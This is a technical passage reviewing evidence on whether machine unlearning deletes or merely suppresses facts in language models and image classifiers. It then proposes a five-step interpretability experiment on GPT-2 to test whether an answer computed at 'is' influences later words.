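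A score of 0 means the unlearned model's states work as well as the original ones, and 1 means they do at least as much damage as the reference model's. The sum includes only layers where the reference copy lowers $s$ by more than 0.05.

In one example from a 16-layer Llama model, none of the first six layers qualified. The receiving model retrieved the answer in its remaining layers even when the copied state did not contain the fact. This is consistent with the model looking up the fact again from the author's name, as GPT-2 can after "the city of". Without the reference copy, this lookup would have made the unlearned state appear to contain the fact.

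Lee and colleagues checked the score on 30 models trained with the authors in question and 30 trained without them. It separated the two groups at 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A logit lens version reached 0.927, and CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' states, reached 0.648. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses CKA among other measures to examine how reversible unlearning is.

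One of the unlearning methods trains the model to answer "I don't know". For one model trained this way, the average erasure over 361 questions was 0.076. It was below 0.05 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions, so the model learned the new reply but kept those facts almost intact. For 21 yes-or-no questions, the average erasure was 0.624. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a name.

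Other methods came much closer to the reference. AltPO, which trains the model on plausible alternative answers, reached 0.816 in the settings that performed best overall. The value that best separated the 60 trained models was 0.77, so by this measure the facts look more absent than hidden after AltPO. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that unlearning only hides facts.

The logit lens can also make information look lost when it is still there. For the answer "historical fiction" in one unlearned model, erasure was 0.801 when measured with the lens and 0.209 with the copying test. If unlearning rotates the internal states, the fixed unembedding can no longer decode them, but the receiving model's later layers may still be able to use them.

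This comparison may still make the erasure look smaller than it is. The unlearned model began as a copy of the receiving model, while the reference model was trained separately, so the unlearned model's states may fit the receiving model better for reasons unrelated to the authors. The check with 60 models can't exclude this bias because none of them had gone through unlearning.

### Whether restoration puts the answer in

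A test that copies or strengthens internal states may produce the right answer because the researchers added it. The earlier edit that raised support for the correct PopQA answers had this problem. The problem is just as serious for *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve unlearning methods on image classifiers, not language models.

Their classifiers had learned general visual features from a large image collection, ImageNet-21K, before fine-tuning on ten classes. One of these classes, birds, was the one to forget. Jang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's state as a small number of active features, to find features specific to birds. When the unlearned classifier looked at a picture of a bird, they changed each of these features to

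$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{orig}}-h_j^{\text{unl}}\big)$$

where $h_j^{\text{orig}}$ is the feature's value in the original classifier. The table gives the share of bird pictures that five of the resulting classifiers labelled correctly.

| Method | Before restoration | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
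| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it. They attribute the retraining result to the pretrained checkpoint, which already contained features for birds.

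That explanation is plausible for the features but not for the label. The retrained classifier had seen no picture labelled "bird" during fine-tuning, so it had no learned connection between bird features and that label for the test to uncover. Yet it gave the label to over 99% of bird pictures after the edit. With $\alpha=1$, the edit would set each feature to its original value. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha=10$, which overshoots the original value by nine times the difference between it and the value before the edit. The size of the edit probably causes at least part of the effect.

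Retraining is also the proper reference for judging whether a method has removed the fine-tuning pictures. If a test detects suppression even in the retrained model, it can't show that another method left something behind. The experiment does show that a classifier can produce the label again when it receives enough of the right features, and that removing one dataset doesn't remove what a model learned from another.

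### Inputs that lack the target

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show how an apparent recovery can mislead. They used a toy network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same axis. After training the network to stop outputting B, they tried two repairs. One restored the bias of B's output, a single number, to its earlier value. The other replaced B's score with its absolute value, which made negative scores positive.

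| | Suppressed | Bias restored | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when B is present | 0.397 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| Error when B is absent | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.9119 |
| Ability to tell the two apart (0.5 is chance) | 0.505 | 0.815 | 0.159 |

The two repairs look equally good on inputs that contain B. But when B is missing, the absolute value produces even larger outputs, because A alone gives B's score a large negative value. Jang and colleagues report no comparable test of whether their edit makes the classifier label other pictures as birds, but they show that removing the selected features from the original classifier affects birds far more than other classes.

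The toy network also shows that "suppressed" can mean different things. An output can be small but still informative. In a version with a smoother output function, called GELU, B's typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but it distinguished inputs with and without B about as well as before (0.851 compared with 0.853). Restoring the bias showed that an output can also stay at zero while the score behind it remains useful.

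In other versions, B's contribution to the compressed state itself weakened. When Samanta and colleagues let training change the compression as well as the output, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then did not help (0.501).

B could weaken even when the training didn't target it. Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 as long as B still occurred in the inputs. When they set B to zero in every input, its vector kept its length. Their explanation is that B disturbs the other outputs without helping to predict them. In a simplified case, the error on those outputs is

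$$L(v)=L(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where $v$ is B's vector, $\sigma_B^2$ is how much B varies, $n$ is the number of outputs and $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs react to the compressed state. Shrinking $v$ lowers the error wherever the other outputs react to it. A trained network could therefore lose part of what it knows as a side effect of learning something else. It is uncertain whether this happens to facts in language models, since the result comes from a network with four hidden numbers.

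The GPT-2 evidence fits the case in which the answer keeps a useful score inside the model even though its output score is low. Subtracting the last MLP's constant vector is also less open to the objection that the intervention injected the answer than copying an answer would be, because the vector was the same for every country.

### Strengthening only what is already there

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, avoid copying anything from an earlier model. They also studied image classifiers, but their target was a learned shortcut, for example recognizing water birds by the water in the background. Various training methods make classifiers rely less on such shortcuts. Lu and Ji tested whether the shortcut could still influence the answer by changing the state $h$ just before the final layer to

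$$h'=h+\beta\,P_c\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average state for class $c$, and $P_c$ keeps only the part along the direction that separates the two backgrounds within that class. Setting $\beta=2$ triples this part. If a picture's state has nothing along that direction, the edit adds nothing, and the classifier's own final layer then gives the answer.

They measured how far accuracy fell in the group of pictures where the classifier did worst, such as land birds in front of water. Accuracy fell by 16.5 to 32.2 percentage points on three datasets, averaged over the methods. It fell by at most 1.2 points on average with directions computed from shuffled background labels, and by at most 0.1 with random directions. Classifiers retrained on data with balanced backgrounds, the reference for this test, lost only 2.2 to 3.0 points, a clear difference that the bird test did not show.

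Linear probes recovered the background of the bird pictures with 84.6% accuracy on average, almost the same as in a classifier with ordinary training (85.0%), so they would not have revealed the difference between methods. The background was similarly readable in all the classifiers, but the final layer could use it much more easily in some than in others.

Lu and Ji's test still relies on information the classifier didn't have, because it uses the picture's true class to choose the direction. When they used the class the model predicted instead, the average falls were smaller, between 13.2 and 25.5 points, so some of the measured effect depends on knowing the true class.

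For language models, the most convincing control is to run the same procedure on a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the training taught it little or nothing about the birthdays left out. The reference copy in Lee and colleagues' experiment serves the same purpose. These controls make both studies better evidence about stored facts than the restored bird labels are.

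### Why a failed recovery does not prove absence

A successful recovery with proper controls needs only one method. Absence would require that every possible method fails. For a set of recovery methods $M$, an experiment that tries only one of them, $m$, gives a lower bound:

$$\max_{m'\in M}\text{accuracy}(m')\;\ge\;\text{accuracy}(m)$$

If $m$ performs no better than chance, we can't infer anything about the others from the bound. In the toy network with the weakened B, a linear probe was close to chance at 0.511, but a more flexible decision-tree probe reached 0.722. When Samanta and colleagues added a little noise to the hidden state, the decision-tree probe also fell to chance. Someone who tried only the linear probe, or only the decision-tree probe with noise, would have concluded that B was gone.

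Relearning can fail in a similar way. It works if one mechanism suppresses many facts, because undoing that mechanism for some facts also releases the rest. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the weights, training on some would not bring back the others. Their low recovery rates for the invented birthdays are therefore consistent with removal but don't establish it.

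The zeros for EU-K in the bird experiment are also ambiguous. EU-K resets some of the classifier's layers and retrains them, and Jang and colleagues interpret its result as effective deletion. But restoring bird features only works if later layers can turn them into the label "bird". If the reset destroyed that ability, the test would fail even if the features were intact in earlier layers.

A model's training history is therefore the best evidence that a fact is absent from its weights. If no training text contained or implied an invented birthday, the model can only guess it. To keep out a real fact, developers would have to filter the data before training, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and then repeat pretraining. A filter could also miss text that implies the fact. If it deleted every sentence naming the capital of France, a model could still infer the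 answer from one sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in the French capital and another that places it in Paris.

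## Experiments that tell a detour from a removal

GPT-2 XL can write "the city of Paris", so its weights contain the fact. It is still unclear whether the computation at "is" contributes to the later "Paris". The five-step experiment proposed below could test this. It combines published methods, and its example figures are invented.

It would be best to run the experiment on both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Only the last layer of GPT-2 small can read a finished answer at "is", compared with about seven layers of GPT-2 XL, so if stored answers matter, they should matter more in GPT-2 XL.

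### Step 1: measure how often the capital returns

The model continues the prompt for each fact. A researcher then counts how many of the outputs that begin with a generic token give the correct answer within, say, the next five tokens. Yan and Jia's data covered 168 countries, so a test of a few hundred facts would have to include other relations, such as the capitals of US states.

With one continuation for each of $N$ facts and a return rate of $R$, the usual 95% interval extends on either side by about

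$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{N}}$$

If the capital returns for 60% of the facts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 81% with 20 facts and from 53% to 67% with 200. Comparing two groups requires more data. If a control group returns a matching name 40% of the time, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of 30 points with 20 facts per group, so the true difference could be zero. With 200 per group, the margin is about 10 points.

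Sampling one prompt 200 times gives a precise rate only for that prompt, so it doesn't replace testing 200 facts. Prompts that share a template also tend to succeed or fail together. In *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of how models learn a name-completion task during training, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) accounted for this by resampling whole templates first and then the items within them.

A high return rate could also occur because the model often names cities anyway. Checking the Finland outputs for "Paris" shows how often a famous capital appears when it isn't the answer. Prompts about invented countries show how often the model names any city when there is no fact to recall. A third control uses real facts that the model hasn't learned. Researchers can identify these by checking whether the model fails even with solved examples in the prompt.

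On the deflationary reading, "the" is only a common way to continue the sentence. Testing this also requires comparing GPT-2 with OpenWebText, the public stand-in for its training data. OpenWebText can be searched for sentences that begin "The capital of France is" or the same words with another country. If the reading is right, GPT-2 should continue with the capital's name or "the" about as often as these sentences do. Some countries will have very few such sentences, so the comparison would have to pool countries.

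### Step 2: cancel the late drop

Lv and colleagues' countermeasures already cancel much of the drop in GPT-2 small. This experiment would also measure how often the right capital then ranks first and how well the altered model predicts the real sentences from step 1. If the drop reflects normal wording, cancelling it should make those predictions worse.

The vector to subtract should come from one set of countries and be tested on another. Dahiya and Blondin used a similar split, in which the prompts that supplied their replacement vectors shared no names or templates with the test prompts.

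Replacing the last MLP's output with its average over all the country prompts, a common form of ablation, would not remove the push towards common words. That push is the same for every country, so the average includes it. The researcher has to subtract this constant push instead.

The first step in GPT-2 XL is to find which layers cause the drop. *Semantic Gravity Wells* did this for banned words by copying the attention output, one layer at a time, from a run without the ban into a run with it, and measuring the change in the banned word's probability. For capitals, a prompt with solved examples could replace the run without the ban, because such examples make the drop smaller in GPT-2 small.

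Subtracting a constant may not be enough in every model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied factual recall in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model's late MLPs lowered the leading token's logit, but they lowered it less after the researchers ablated an attention layer that supported that token. If GPT-2 XL works the same way, part of its drop grows with the support for "Paris", and subtracting a constant will miss that part.

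### Step 3: choose the first word

Next, the researcher writes the first word of the model's output. For each fact, the researcher tries "the", "not" and a wrong city such as "Rome". The model continues from each word many times, which gives an estimate of how often the answer follows that word. Because all three conditions use the same facts, differences in how well the model knows them don't affect the comparison.

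Forcing a word that the model would almost never choose may make the sentence continue oddly, so the forced word should be the wrong city that the model ranks highest.

Even so, putting "Rome" into the text changes more than the grammar. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small, L10H7, that lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the score of a second one, which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, this behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText.

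After "The capital of France is Rome", copy suppression may make a second "Rome" less likely. This could raise the probability of "Madrid" as well as "Paris", so a rise in "Paris" is evidence of recall only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in other capitals that are not in the text.

The original prompt contains "France" but not "Paris", so copy suppression may partly explain why "France" falls in the late layers, but it can't explain why "Paris" does.

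### Step 4: block "France", then "is"

To find where the later name comes from, the researcher gives every run the same opening, "the city of", and blocks attention from these three words to earlier ones. The block has to cover all three words at every layer. If it covered only "of", that word could still get information about France from "the" or "city".

This step is unusually simple because only one word, "is", follows "France" in the prompt, so that word is the only other place in the prompt that can hold information about the country.

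| Can later words read "France"? | Can they read "is"? | Possible sources of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A new lookup, or information stored at "is" |
| Yes | No | A new lookup from "France" |
| No | Yes | Information stored at "is" |
| No | No | Only the general likelihood of "Paris" after these words |

The last row is a check on the software. With both words blocked, the France and Finland prompts must give identical probabilities, since nothing else in the text differs.

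The information stored at "is" could be the finished answer or just the country, from which later layers could still work out the capital. By Blackwell's figures, only layers 42 to 48 of GPT-2 XL have access to the finished answer. Blocking "is" only in those layers would therefore cut off the finished answer but leave most of the earlier information about the country available. If "Paris" stays just as likely, the model didn't need a stored answer.

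The method of blocking may also affect the result. Yan and Jia set the chosen attention weights to zero, so the head receives less input overall. Another method is to exclude the word before the weights are scaled to sum to one, which makes the head attend more to other words. A finding that holds under both methods is more convincing.

The step also needs a comparison with blocks that should be harmless. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) blocked the attention link its models needed to match brackets and, as a control, blocked randomly chosen links. In the France prompt, "of" could be the control word. The first word, "The", is less suitable because many GPT-2 heads attend to the first token whatever it is.

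### Why a blocked source can look unimportant

Later components sometimes make up for part of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the leading token than before.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads as

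$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's final logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on general text in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even ended up higher than before the ablation.

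By one estimate, the final normalization may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream's vector, so the normalization scales the vector down less and the remaining contributions count for more. Replacing the output with zeros can distort this scaling especially strongly.

Copy suppression is another source of self-repair. McDougall and colleagues used sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then hands something over, so the correct next word is "John". They ablated the heads that copy the correct name to the output. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, then had less copying to suppress, so they lowered the name's score less. The two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

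Self-repair affects both blocks in step 4. With "France" blocked, the model may draw on "is" more than it normally does. If "Paris" survives, that shows "is" contains enough information, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. With "is" blocked, extra input from "France" could hide a contribution that "is" normally makes.

Testing the blocks separately and together helps tell a detour from a removal. If "Paris" survives either block alone but not both together, the model can use either source. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows why the combined test is necessary. It ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by importance to see whether the ranking picked out eight known backup heads. When heads were ablated one at a time, the ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the three main heads were removed first, it scored 0.94.

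Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't need to react to damage to produce self-repair. Some components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and they oppose it less when the signal is weaker. If $\lambda$ is the signal's strength, the contribution of component $r$ is

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

with $\lambda=1$ in the unmodified run, 0 with no signal and −1 with the opposite signal. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component works against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They had picked components that write words for truth or falsehood, so these shares don't apply to whole models.

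This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. The disagreement may be partly due to the difference between a narrow true-or-false task and general text. It suggests weakening attention to "France" gradually in step 4, as well as blocking it. A steady response would suggest that the opposition was already there, while a sudden change would suggest that another component takes over.

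### Step 5: exchange the state at "is"

The most direct test for a stored answer is to replace it with a different one. The researcher runs the Finland prompt, takes the cached keys and values at "is", and substitutes them for those in the France run. The prompt still contains "France", and the opening is still "the city of". If the model copies its answer from "is", "Helsinki" should become more likely.

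With $z$ for the logit of "Helsinki" minus the logit of "Paris", the contribution of "is" is

$$s=\frac{z_{\text{exchange}}-z_{\text{France}}}{z_{\text{Finland}}-z_{\text{France}}}$$

A value of 0 means the exchange had no effect, and 1 means it moved the comparison between the two cities as far as changing the country in the prompt would. Exchanging the cached vectors of both the country and "is" must give exactly 1, because the later words then receive the same information as in the Finland run. As in step 4, limiting the exchange to layers 42 to 48 mainly tests for the finished answer.

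Pal and colleagues moved states into unrelated prompts, which contained no competing fact. Leaving "France" in the text makes the test harder to pass, since a stored "Helsinki" has to outweigh a new lookup of "Paris". A positive result would show that the model uses the state at "is" to produce the later words, even when the right country is in the text.

The change in $z$ could come from damage to "Paris" rather than support for "Helsinki". Dahiya and Blondin ran into this problem with an early training checkpoint of Pythia 160M, a small model. Replacing the state at a repeated name with one from a matching prompt raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.953 logits. Replacing it with a random vector of the same length raised the relative score by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the original state.

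Including a city that neither run supports, such as "Tokyo", fixes this problem for capitals. The exchange counts as successful if "Helsinki" gains on both "Paris" and "Tokyo". A random vector at "is" provides a further control because it may lower "Paris" but should not favour "Helsinki".

### Patches that create the effect they measure

Researchers often copy only one direction of a state, chosen by training because it changes the output strongly. This can produce an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with two perpendicular directions. One differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other could change the output but has the same value in both prompts. Suppose training finds the direction halfway between them:

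$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(v_{\text{no effect}}+v_{\text{unused}}\right)$$

If the prompts differ by 2 along the direction with no effect, their states differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$. Copying that difference adds

$$\sqrt2\,v=v_{\text{no effect}}+v_{\text{unused}}$$

The patch therefore adds one unit along the unused direction, where the two original runs didn't differ. This changes the output even though the model wasn't using that direction to tell the prompts apart.

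Makelov and colleagues found such cases in factual recall. Patching a trained direction inside an MLP could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Copying the MLP's entire internal state, which included that direction, had almost no effect. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this interpretation and argues that such effects can still be meaningful.

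Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a practical rule that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. They compare the effect of every trained direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. In one sentence template, copying the whole state at the last word had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but a trained direction moved the output about half as far as changing the entire input did. Most excess effects of this kind were much smaller. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute them largely to training methods that reward a bigger change in the output.

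Step 5 should therefore exchange the whole state. Even then, the model may respond unusually, because no ordinary text has "France" in one position and a state from the Finland run in the next. Mixing the two states in several proportions would show whether "Helsinki" gains steadily or only near a full exchange. Amplifying the difference beyond a full exchange would be riskier, because in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments the straight-line relation held between the two natural values but broke down outside them.

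### Parts of the design that researchers have tried on other tasks

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) comes close to step 5. It looked for internal features that were active at "is" and favoured a noun that would come after "a" or "an", as in "an accountant". Strengthening these features often made the models write the noun, but seldom the matching article. So a state at "is" can influence a word beyond the next one, but this doesn't show how much the model normally relies on such features. Qwen3-14B had many of them active, while smaller models seldom had any, so the result is only weak support for a stored answer in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters.

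The line-break experiments in *Where's the Plan?* used rhyming couplets, in which the end of the first line determines the rhyme of the second. The second line's rhyme was readable at the line break in models from all three families, but all except Gemma-3-27B relied on the original rhyme word throughout. The equivalent result for capitals would be that "Paris" is readable at "is" but the model relies on "France" to produce the later words.

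### What each reading predicts

The table compares the three readings for facts the model knows. "Detour" means the answer computed at "is" helps produce the later name. "Removal" means nothing at "is" helps, so a later name requires a new lookup.

| Step | Detour | Removal | Deflationary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return rate | Clearly above the controls | Above the controls only if the model looks the capital up again | First words and return rate match real sentences |
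| 2. Cancel the drop | The capital often comes first | The capital still doesn't come first | The capital comes first more often, but the model predicts real sentences worse |
| 3. Choose the first word | The capital returns after "the" and often after a hedge | Any return depends on a new lookup | The capital follows each natural opening as often as in real text |
| 4. Block "France" or "is" | Blocking "is" lowers the capital, including in the late layers alone | Only blocking "France" lowers it | No prediction |
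| 5. Exchange the state at "is" | The other country's capital gains | The original capital stays ahead, with no specific gain for the other | No prediction |
| Outcome that would refute it | The capital returns, but steps 4 and 5 show no contribution from "is" | The late-layer exchange specifically raises the other capital | Real sentences name the capital at once far more often than the model does, or cancelling the drop improves predictions of them |

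Finding that "is" contributes nothing would refute the detour only if the combined block in step 4 rules out a hidden backup. Step 2 is a weaker test of removal than step 5, because the capital may stay low after the correction only because the correction missed part of the drop. The partial recovery in GPT-2 small already counts against removal from the final state at "is", but it doesn't show that what remains there affects later words.

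The deflationary reading explains why "the" comes first but not how the model later finds "Paris", so it makes no prediction for steps 4 and 5 and is compatible with either a stored answer or a new lookup. It could also be wrong for sentences about capitals even if the last layer improves predictions on most other text, because a constant push towards common words can help on average and still be too strong after "The capital of France is".
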